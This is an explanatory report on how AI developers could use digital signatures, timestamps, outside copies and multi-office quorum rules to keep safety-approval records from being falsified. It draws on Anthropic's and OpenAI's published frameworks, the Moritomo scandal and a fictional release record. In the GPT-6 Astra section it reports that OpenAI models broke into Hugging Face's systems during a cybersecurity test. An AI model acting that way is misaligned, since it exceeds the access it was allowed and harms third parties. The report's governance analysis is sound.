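# Separating signing authority among safety staff, executives and boards inside AI developers

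## Safety approvals, signatures and the ways a record can be falsified

Companies that build large AI models have to decide at several points whether a model is safe enough to train, use internally or release. An approval record is the document that permits one of these steps and states the grounds and conditions for doing so. It can be a form in a ticketing system or a page of minutes, in which case anyone who administers the system where it is stored can change its wording months later.

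A digital signature is a number computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone can check it, and the check fails if the text has changed since signing. Some approvals could therefore require signatures from people in different positions, so that none of them could rewrite the record alone. The safety staff, the executives and the board could all hold signing authority, which is the recognised power to make an approval valid by signing it. For AI developers this is mostly a proposal, and most of the experience with it comes from other fields.

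### Why the wording matters later

Most people who read an approval record do so some time after the approval. A board wants to know whether management kept to the terms the directors heard about, and a court or regulator may ask who knew of a danger and when. An accident inquiry most needs to see the conditions attached to the approval, because an accident that follows a broken condition calls for a different remedy from one that no condition covered.

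Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported that in winter 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises Hagey's account, along with another episode, in which Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and Altman did not tell the board.

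A related dispute reached court in May 2026. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi draws on Hagey's article to describe what appears to be the same exchange, about GPT-4 Turbo, and adds that the head lawyer denied saying this.

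People in these accounts disagreed about what a committee or a lawyer had approved, but nobody altered a document. A signed record open to the directors could have settled the question of the three enhancements in minutes. It would have helped less with the Indian test, because there was no approval to look up.

### Record 41

At a fictional developer, record 41, dated 3 March, approves the release of a model. The safety officer has set the condition that a person must confirm each command before the model sends it to industrial equipment. The safety officer, the chief executive and an independent director (a board member with no job in the company) sign the record. In September, at a customer's chemical plant where the confirmation step is switched off, the model closes a valve and the resulting pressure injures two workers. The chief executive now wants record 41 to show no condition, because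 the condition shows that the company sold the product in breach of its own terms. The altered record would show instead that the safety officer passed the product as safe and that he merely relied on her.

Suppose a safety approval is dated 3 March and someone later wants to remove a clause from it. If only the company's records system protects the record, he can have an administrator open the file, delete the clause and save. The same administrator can reset the modification date, edit the access log and overwrite the backups. An investigator who opens the file in October will find a document dated 3 March, with only people's memories and stray copies as evidence that it was changed.

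After a sale of state land became a scandal in February 2017, officials at Japan's Finance Ministry rewrote 14 finalised documents. The ministry had sold the land, appraised at 956 million yen, for 134 million to Moritomo Gakuen, a school operator with ties to the prime minister's wife. The ministry later admitted to nearly 200 alterations (Carlson, 2020), and its own inquiry found that they brought the documents into line with answers a senior official, Nobuhisa Sagawa, had given in parliament. Officials removed the names of several politicians (The Japan Times, *Finance Ministry admits to altering Moritomo documents*, 2018) and wording about appraising the land "in response to proposals from the school" (The Japan Times, *Finance Ministry releases Moritomo documents*, 2018).

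The scheme failed because other versions of the documents existed. DW's *Japan's Finance Ministry admits to doctoring documents* (2018) reported that the master copies had already gone to prosecutors when the Asahi newspaper reported the discrepancies, and that opposition lawmakers released both the original and changed texts.

Establishing who was responsible for the alterations was much harder than proving they had happened. A regional official who took his own life left a note about orders from superiors in Tokyo, yet prosecutors judged the evidence too weak to indict anyone. *Japan Finance Ministry Discloses Last Set of Moritomo Papers* reports that the last batch, about 28,000 pages, contains no specific instructions from Sagawa. Carlson relates the affair to *sontaku*, the habit of acting on what a powerful person seems to want without waiting for an order. The chief executive in the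 example may not need to give an order either. He may also face less outside scrutiny than the ministry, which answered to a parliament and a public records law. A private company may have no outsider asking for its files until after an accident.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a document. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Removing the condition from record 41, or even a single comma, changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash. But a hash stored next to the record gives little protection, because whoever edits the record can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

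A digital signature closes that gap by bringing in a secret:

1. The signer's device generates a private key, *sk*, which is a large secret number, and derives from it a public key, *pk*. Working back from *pk* to *sk* should be infeasible.
2. To sign record *m*, the device computes the hash *H(m)* and then the signature *σ = Sign(sk, H(m))*.
3. Anyone who has the record, the signature and the public key can run *Verify(pk, H(m), σ)*, which returns yes or no.

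A successful signature check means that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text, but it doesn't establish who that person was. Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, a guideline from the US standards institute NIST, requires assurance that the public key is valid, that its owner possesses the private key, and that the owner is the person named. A developer would therefore need an authoritative key list showing whose public keys count, for which office and between which dates. If the chief executive can edit that list, he can enter a public key of his own beside the safety officer's name and sign as her.

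### Six acts of falsification

There are at least six ways to falsify a record, and a valid signature helps against only some of them. In every row of the table, the safety officer signed the original record 41, and her private key is still secret unless otherwise noted.

| Act | In the case of record 41 | Does her one valid signature expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a signature | The chief executive writes an unconditional approval and attaches an invented signature in her name | Yes, the check against her public key fails |
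| Altering a signed record | He deletes the condition and leaves her signature in place | Yes, the text no longer matches the signature |
| Backdating a new record | In September someone with access to her key signs an unconditional version and dates it 3 March | No |
| Deleting a record | Record 41 disappears, signature included | No |
| Never making a record | The company releases the model without any approval | No |
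| Signing a false record | In March she signs a text that leaves out the condition she had set | No |

Both "yes" cases depend on somebody running the check and on the company treating an unsigned approval as no approval. If the company accepts unsigned approvals, the chief executive can remove the signature and present the text alone.

A signature's protection against forgery also depends on the mathematics behind it, and researchers disclosed weaknesses in several cryptographic schemes in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was at risk. A more serious disclosure followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had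 separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. None of the weaknesses were in NIST's post-quantum standards, and none posed an immediate threat to the public.

The statement did not name the affected algorithms, but the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred them from the list of algorithms that the US National Security Agency told organisations to look for. He concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of the widely used Ed25519 and P-256 signatures, are probably broken or significantly weaker than cryptographers had thought, and he recommends moving to ML-DSA, one of the NIST standards. This is one expert's inference, but a developer choosing a scheme today for records that may matter in ten years has little reason to assume he is wrong. Valsorda also notes that, for authentication generally, adopting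 a new scheme gives protection only once nobody accepts the vulnerable keys any longer. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes more broadly that readiness depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them.

Even when a signature scheme is mathematically sound, someone who can use the signing key may still be able to falsify a record. Suppose record 41 needs only one signature. If the company keeps the key on a server that signs whatever the records system sends it, the chief executive's administrator can submit the edited text and get back a valid signature. If the chief executive holds the key, he can delete the condition, sign again and keep the original date without the administrator's help.

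If only the safety officer holds the signing key, an executive can no longer rewrite the record by himself. But he could still get it changed by persuading, threatening or replacing her, or by getting hold of the device that stores the key. The safety officer could also falsify the record herself. If she had approved a release without conditions and an accident followed, she would have a strong reason to insert a condition afterward, and her signature on the altered version would pass the check. These weaknesses are the basic reason for requiring several offices to sign.

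Adding signatures does not help when nobody made a record. The Indian test of GPT-4 belongs in the table's row for missing records, and the remedy there is to make release impossible without a valid record. When a record is false, a signature at least shows who vouched for it, which may make a careful person hesitate, but it does not make the text true.

### Dates, logs and outside copies

Backdating works because the signer, or the signer's computer, supplies the date. Barker (2009) states in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* that a signing time written inside a signed message gives no assurance that the message was signed then, unless there is reason to trust the source of the time. If the safety officer gives way in September and signs an unconditional version dated 3 March, there will be two versions of record 41 that both pass the check, and the signatures won't show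 which is older.

The same weakness undermines revocation, a notice that withdraws trust in a key from a stated time. If the safety officer resigns and the company revokes her key from 1 October, her March signature should remain valid and any signature made after 1 October should fail. But a thief with the old key can backdate a new signature to 3 March. Without independent evidence of when each signature was made, a reader must either accept the forgery or reject the genuine record 41 as well. A chief executive who controls the notices could discredit the March signature by announcing that the officer's key had been unsafe since 1 March.

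Barker's remedy combines two kinds of evidence to show when a document was signed. Whoever will check the signature can give the signer fresh data, such as a random number, to include, which proves that the document was signed after the number existed. An outside service called a trusted timestamp authority signs the document's hash together with the time, which proves that the document was signed before the timestamp. Backdating is still a problem, but NIST (2025) proposed withdrawing the guideline because newer ANSI and ISO standards cover timestamping more fully.

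A timestamp authority could itself backdate, or lose its key. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a way to reduce the trust it needs in 1991, by chaining hashes together. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

*hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)*

Changing record 41 changes the hash *h₄₁*, which changes *h₄₂*, and so on to the end of the log. Removing record 41 or inserting another record has the same effect.

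*Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes a linking scheme in which the service's stamp for each customer includes the previous customer's identity, time and document hash. The service also tells each customer who came next, so a sceptic can ask the neighbours for their stamps and check that they match. This works when the customers are strangers, but inside one developer the same administrator looks after a record and its neighbours. He can change the text, recompute every later hash in well under a second and present a log with no visible break.

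A dated copy of a record, or of its hash, keeps someone from rewriting the record undetected if the copy is held by a party the company does not control. When records are hashed in a chain, one recent hash is enough to verify everything before it. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber with the chain's current hash printed in the New York Times, where nobody can change it because the day's newspapers can't be recalled and reprinted.

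If the developer deposits *h₄₁* with an outside auditor on 4 March, the chief executive cannot falsify record 41 in September, even with all three signers' private keys, because no unconditional text will produce the deposited hash. The deposit also helps if the signature scheme is later broken, provided the hash function remains secure. Delay weakens this protection. If the developer made deposits only at the end of each quarter, everyone involved would have until 31 March to agree on a different record 41.

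According to Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, a timestamp certificate establishes that a document existed in exactly its current form at the stated time. A reader needs the document itself to check this. If the chief executive destroys every copy of record 41 and the auditor holds only the hash, the inquiry can tell that a record is missing but cannot recover the condition. The auditor therefore needs the full text to guard against deletion. Sagawa acknowledged destroying documents, according to KSL's *Japan govt altered documents in scandal linked to Abe's wife*, and Carlson notes that the ministry discarded key papers on the land sale in accordance with the storage rules of the time.

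## Who approves frontier models at AI developers now

A safety officer, a chief executive and a director all sign the fictional record 41. Real developers give these offices unequal roles in approving frontier models, the most capable models of their time. At Anthropic, two people decide and the board usually learns of the decision afterwards. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, but the board can reverse it. Requiring signatures from all three offices would therefore change who holds power at these companies as well as how they keep records.

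### Anthropic

Anthropic's main safety document is the Risk Report, an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models that it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets out how the company approves one:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
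3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, review the report with the comments and approve it. They also decide on any plans to develop or deploy models that follow from it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body set up to protect the company's mission.

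The procedure has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the safety officer disagree in step 3. Since both have to approve, it probably means that either can block a report, which would give the safety officer a veto. But the text could also describe a joint decision in which the chief executive's view prevails. A quorum rule for Anthropic, which would define which combinations of signatures make a record valid, would have to settle this. If both signatures were necessary, a chief executive who overruled the officer could not produce a valid record.

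The board and the trust must themselves approve the report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its models pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. Because this argument can justify releasing a model that the company considers dangerous in absolute terms, it makes sense to require more approvers. However, the policy does not assign anyone to decide what counts as a major role. The two people who approve the reports probably decide, and if so, they can influence whether the board's approval is needed.

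A Risk Report is a poor match for record 41, which permits one release of one model. The report covers many models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic does not publish one with each new model. The Responsible Scaling Officer has a separate duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions", which covers individual releases. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

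Some scrutiny of internal use comes after the decision. When Anthropic starts using a high-risk model internally between two reports, the next report has to discuss how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. That discussion will depend on whatever the company wrote down at the time, and the policy doesn't prescribe a form for that record.

The policy also does not specify who appoints or dismisses the Responsible Scaling Officer. It is clearer who appoints the directors, because Anthropic had to describe this when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust will appoint a majority of the directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Fortune reported at the time of the filing that trustees may not directly hold company stock, and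 that the trust's power to elect directors has no end date but can be amended. As long as the trust has that power, a director it chose could sign or refuse to sign without owing the seat to the chief executive.

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust.

### Copies of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic circulates its Risk Reports internally, which helps protect them from being quietly rewritten and requires no signatures. At least 200 employees receive each final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Before July 2026, all regular-clearance staff received the unredacted version. Anthropic narrowed the group because some material might be too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

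Suppose record 41 had been part of such a report. A chief executive who removed the condition in September would have to hope that none of the 200 readers had kept the March text or could remember it. The risk would depend on how the company distributed the report. If all 200 had a link to one file on the company's server, an administrator could change what they all saw by editing that file. Downloaded copies would be on company laptops, which the company could probably wipe. An employee who took a copy home would have good evidence, but might be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

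Including the report's hash in the email that announces it would be an easy improvement. Any reader could save the hash and check later whether the company's file still matches.

A copy of the report held outside the company would be stronger evidence. Anthropic must send a report to at least one external reviewer if it covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review, a power it gained in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require.

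A reviewer who kept that text could prove in September what the condition had been in March. But Anthropic may split a report among several reviewers by subject, so only one of them might have the relevant page. For reports that get no external review, only the trustees and directors have full copies outside management and staff. The trustees' copies would serve the same purpose if the trustees stored them outside the company's systems.

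About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Signed approvals would make this check much easier.

### OpenAI

OpenAI gives the decision to fewer people. Under Appendix B of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal body of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model. It can recommend deployment, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or recommend different conditions and stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or a person he designates, then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

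Leadership also appoints the group's chair, and appoints its members for one-year terms that it can renew. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a recommendation may be one person's view. Mira Murati's court testimony concerned a claim that a model could skip an earlier internal safety board. Under the 2025 framework, leadership can openly proceed without the advisory group, since the group has no "ability to 'filibuster'".

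Under these rules, the safety officer's condition in record 41 would only have been advice. The chief executive could have released the model in March without the confirmation step and without forging anything. He would still have had a motive to alter the file after the accident, because it would show that he had rejected a warning. So a signature from the safety staff would be useful even at a company where they have no veto, because it could preserve a reliable record of what they advised.

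OpenAI promises to document the reports the advisory group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. In the same passage, OpenAI does not promise to document leadership's own decision, although it does promise to publish its reasons for major deployments.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the EU, partly fills that gap. OpenAI now records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. A customer switching off the confirmation step would be one such condition. The framework does not specify who writes the justification, whether anyone signs it, or how the company protects it from later changes.

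OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. If the directors do nothing, the decision stands. For EU purposes, another board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the most serious risks under the Frontier Governance Framework. A rule requiring "a director's signature" at OpenAI would have to specify which board.

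OpenAI's safety committee has become more independent of management. When it was announced, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024). By November 2025 it had four members under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Fortune (2025) described it as having the authority to halt releases it finds unsafe.

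Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who led that work at OpenAI until 2021, joined in September 2026, bringing the membership to five if nobody has left. *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (Axios, 2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. But the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so any formal authority he has to approve or block a model comes from the nonprofit.

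The standing of safety staff within the company is less settled. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The Frontier Governance Framework gives the Head of Preparedness a right to propose changes to it. If a position like that held signing authority, a reorganisation could leave nobody entitled to sign, or let leadership choose who inherits the authority.

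### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after publicly making several safety decisions about the model over the previous month. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee.

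Astra was not involved in the break-in, but it soon raised a similar worry. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. The company restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards were sufficient for release.

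The rating, the pause, the restart of training and the release could each have had its own approval record. But OpenAI's announcements, including its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day of the release, attribute the decisions to "we" and name no officer or committee. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long technical document on the model's safety, is more specific. It states that an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch. This follows the procedure in Appendix B.

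OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether the company releases new models such as Astra, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's announcements don't make clear how the committee used this power for Astra. Its members may have voted to release the model, reviewed leadership's decision without a vote, or simply let that decision stand.

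Outsiders can't tell whether directors chose not to veto a release or never reviewed it. If a release needed the committee's signature, the directors' silence could no longer be taken as approval. This requirement would delay releases because part-time directors would have to study the evidence each time, and OpenAI gives more frequent releases as one of its reasons for revising the framework in 2025.

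CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported in September that OpenAI had decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Developers should record refusals as well as approvals, because anyone who reads a later approval of the same model will want to know what the objection was and what changed.

The system card shows how a company can revise a safety document honestly. Its change log has six entries from 9 to 29 September, including one that corrects health-benchmark scores after a misconfigured evaluation. Anyone who saved the original card can compare the two versions. Outsiders cannot compare versions of the internal safeguards report, which is closer to an approval record than the public summary is. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers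 "by externally verifiable behavior and results". A signed approval, with a copy held outside the company, would let outsiders verify who approved Astra and on what terms, though they would still have to judge the safeguards by other means.

The procedure may soon change. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

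### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other developers published frameworks in 2025 that specified less about individual decision-makers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 allowed the general release of a model with dangerous capabilities only if a governance body found the case for its safety adequate. The bodies it listed were internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, left the decision to a leadership team, which could request more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release. In August 2025, xAI planned to appoint an owner for each main area of risk.

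Signing is more complicated when a council makes the decision than when a named officer does. Either every member signs, which is slow, or the chair signs for the council, which is weaker evidence because it doesn't prove how the others voted or even that they met.

### The EU Code of Practice and approval by the board

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets out in more detail how a developer should divide these responsibilities. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing "systemic" risks (the large-scale risks of the most capable models), managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. They spread these duties across a supervisory body such as the board, the executives, the operational teams and internal or external auditors.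 OpenAI meets this requirement by giving OpenAI Ireland's board an oversight role.

Signatories also report to the European AI Office, which regulates these models, on why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed. They keep documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after it enters the EU market. The report could be a very useful copy held outside the company, because the regulator receives a full account around the time of release. However, the Code does not require cryptographic signatures, and the report would not protect a condition that the company left out of it.

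The Code lets each company decide whether its directors approve individual models. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has suggested that the board should sign off on models above a certain capability level. If OpenAI had set such a rule at the Critical level, Astra would have needed the board's approval, but its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated one level lower, would not have. Directors would have far fewer releases to study under this rule than if they had to approve every model.

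A capability threshold also seems harder to evade than Anthropic's current trigger for board approval, because management can choose whether to rely on an argument about marginal risk but has less control over how well a model performs on a test. Thresholds can still be disputed. OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level to confirming it, and someone would have had to decide whether doubt alone was enough to involve the board. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in both April and July 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the board must approve models above a threshold, management should not be able to redefine that threshold without the board's agreement.

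### Offices by company

No developer publicly reports having several offices cryptographically sign its safety approvals. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe requiring more than one person to approve access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but their published rules contain no similar requirement for deciding that a model is safe. The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI refer to their 2025 frameworks.

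| Company | Safety function | Executive leadership | Board or trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves Risk Reports with the chief executive, and approves relevant development and deployment decisions; no published rule on who appoints the officer | The chief executive approves Risk Reports with the officer | The board and the trust receive approved reports, and must approve those that rely heavily on marginal risk; the trust appoints most directors |
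| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership appoints its members and chair | The chief executive or his designee decides, with or without the group | The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions; the board can reverse them |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils judge whether the case for safety is adequate | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | Research teams and other reviewers assess the remaining risk | A leadership team approves the release | Not specified |
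| xAI | Planned owners for each main area of risk | Not specified | Not specified |

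## Dual control and the choice of required signatures

Requiring several offices to sign a safety approval is a form of dual control, in which an action needs at least two people acting together. Banks have long used such rules to protect gold, and armies have used them to protect missiles. A developer that applies dual control to approval records also has to decide whose signatures are enough and what happens when a signer refuses.

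### From vault keys to computer files

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, describes an English railway company that in 1855 shipped gold in safes with two locks and kept the keys in different towns. By 1904 a committee of American bankers was complaining that vault attendants often handled both keys to a customer's safe-deposit box, sometimes while the customer was out of sight. One person could similarly control two signatures at an AI developer if the same assistant looked after the signing devices of the chief executive and a director.

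In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included dual control among eight design principles for computer security. They called it separation of privilege and credited the observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one because different people or organisations can keep the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. They also mentioned a file that can change only if two users agree, which is close to what an approval record needs.

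In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney described a version of dual control for business data, called separation of duty. A company divides a transaction into parts and gives each part to a different person. When it buys goods, one employee places the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises payment, so nobody acting alone can pay for goods that never arrived.

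Clark and Wilson's division of different jobs among employees suits safety approvals better than the vault arrangement, in which two people do the same job together. Three signatures give a reader more assurance when each signer has checked something different than when all three have read the same summary. The safety officer could vouch for the test results and the conditions, the chief executive could accept the remaining risk, and the director could confirm that the board had heard the same account.

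The current glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *dual authorization* as requiring at least two authorised people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. An independent director may not be able to tell whether a dangerous-capability test was sound, but can notice that a condition the safety officer described to the board is missing from the text. The director's signature would therefore provide dual control over the wording of record 41 and much less control over the science behind it.

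Under the PCI Security Standards Council's entry on *dual control*, written for the payment-card industry, two people are equally responsible for protecting the material, and neither may use it alone. For some tasks, such as creating a key by hand, they must also divide knowledge of the key between them. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a NIST draft, defines this "split-knowledge procedure" as making a key from several shares, each known to only one party. Any *k* of the *n* shares are enough to construct the key, and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. The 2020 edition was still the one to follow in August 2026, when Encryption Consulting last updated *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* (2020).

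Split knowledge, which limits what each person knows, does not apply to the signers of record 41 because each has a complete key of their own. They are still under dual control, which limits what each person can do, if no single signature makes the record valid.

### Model weights and approval records

OpenAI and Anthropic already use dual control for access to model weights. Under a non-binding plan that Anthropic published in October 2024, no employee would have standing high-privilege access to the weights. Someone who needed access would get it temporarily after giving a reason, confirming the request on a hardware device and obtaining an employee's approval.

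These companies therefore have staff who are used to asking a colleague for permission, and probably some software they could adapt. But records and assets need different kinds of protection. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished between unauthorised release of information, unauthorised changes to it and unauthorised denial of its use. Stealing weights is unauthorised release. Discovering the theft later does not get the copy back, so the control has to work before anyone reaches the weights. A company can restore a falsified or deleted record if somebody notices and has a good copy. Keeping extra copies of record 41 therefore makes it harder to rewrite, though doing the same with the weights would give thieves more targets.

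Saltzer and Schroeder compared protection by detection to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, which the next user will notice. They doubted that this would work well in computers, where a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the internal record of it. Signatures and copies of the record kept outside the system largely solve this problem.

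A company can also put the deletion of records under dual control. Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION* page reproduces a NIST security control that requires two people to approve moving or deleting chosen audit information. This would stop the chief executive's administrator from deleting record 41 through the normal menus, but not an administrator who can alter the software that counts the approvals or reach the disks directly. It's still worth having, because signatures don't prevent deletion.

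Safety approvals also differ from approvals for access to weights in who can act as the second person. Two engineers from the same team can approve access to weights, since they mainly have to confirm that the request is genuine. The offices that approve a release have different interests in the decision, so it matters a great deal which two people sign.

### Who can approve and who can block

A quorum rule can be defined by listing the smallest groups whose signatures make a record valid. That list also determines which groups can block a record by refusing to sign, because a blocking group must include at least one member of every group that could approve the record. The smallest blocking groups are still worth listing, since they show who has a veto.

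Three possible rules for record 41 are:

- **Rule A:** All three offices sign, with one key each. Only the full trio can approve, and any one of them can block.
- **Rule B:** Any two of the three offices sign. Any pair can approve, and any pair can block.
- **Rule C:** Each office has two keyholders, and one from each office signs. Eight different trios can approve (2 × 2 × 2). To block a record, both keyholders in the same office have to refuse.

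Under rule B, the chief executive and the director can approve a release without the safety officer. They could have left out her condition in March. In September they could sign an unconditional version, backdate it to 3 March, and have a record with as many valid signatures as the rule requires. Rule B also lets the safety officer and the director approve a release that the chief executive opposes, though he could presumably decline to ship the product. Counting signatures this way makes sense when the signers are interchangeable, such as three administrators who guard a backup, but much less so when the company chose them for their different responsibilities.

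Rule C always involves the safety function, but it weakens the safety officer. If she refuses to sign, the chief executive can take the record to her deputy, who may be more junior and easier to persuade. The company could let the deputy sign only when the officer is away, and require the record to give the reason. It could also use a rota to set in advance which keyholder signs, which would keep the chief executive from choosing the more agreeable one. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* page reproduces NIST guidance that recommends considering rotation to reduce collusion.

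Rule C also makes it harder to investigate two conflicting versions of record 41 if both have enough valid signatures. Under rules A and B, any two groups that can approve have at least one member in common. If nobody's key was stolen, at least one person must have signed both versions, and an investigator can ask that person why. Under rule C, one trio could sign the conditional version and their three alternates could sign the unconditional one. Nobody would have signed both, and each group might believe its version was the real one. A developer that adopts rule C therefore needs a numbered log, with outside copies, to establish which version counts.

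### The chances of a stalled approval and a forged one

Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder, but it also makes it more likely that a lost key will hold up a legitimate approval. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period, such as a year, each key has a 5% chance of being lost (*l* = 0.05) and a 2% chance of being stolen (*t* = 0.02), and that keys are lost or stolen independently of one another.

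Signing stalls when the remaining keys cannot make a valid record:

- Rule A stalls if anyone loses a key: 1 − (1 − *l*)³ = 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.
- Rule B stalls if at least two of the three lose their keys: 3*l*²(1 − *l*) + *l*³ = 0.73%.
- Rule C stalls if both keyholders in any office lose their keys: 1 − (1 − *l*²)³ = 0.75%.

Thieves can forge a record when the keys they have stolen are enough to make a valid one:

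- Under rule A they need all three keys: *t*³ = 0.0008%.
- Under rule B they need at least two: 3*t*²(1 − *t*) + *t*³ = 0.12%.
- Under rule C they need at least one from each office: (1 − (1 − *t*)²)³ = 0.006%.

| Rule | Signing stalls | Thieves can forge | Insiders needed to falsify a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all three offices, one key each | 14.3% | 0.0008% | Three |
| B: any two of three offices | 0.73% | 0.12% | Two |
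| C: one of two keyholders from each office | 0.75% | 0.006% | Three |

Signing stalls about equally often under rules B and C because each has three pairs of keys whose joint loss would stop it. Forgery is about 19 times less likely under rule C than under rule B, since thieves need three keys instead of two. It is nearly eight times more likely than under rule A, because any of eight sets of three keys would be enough to forge a signature. On these figures rule C looks like the best compromise, though the company has to train six keyholders and keep them informed.

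One could also repair rule B by requiring the safety officer's signature plus either of the others. Signing would then stall with probability 1 − (1 − *l*)(1 − *l*²), or 5.2%, and thieves could forge a record with probability *t*(1 − (1 − *t*)²), or 0.08%. Nobody could bypass the safety officer, but two insiders would still be enough to sign a record, and the company could leave out either its board or its chief executive.

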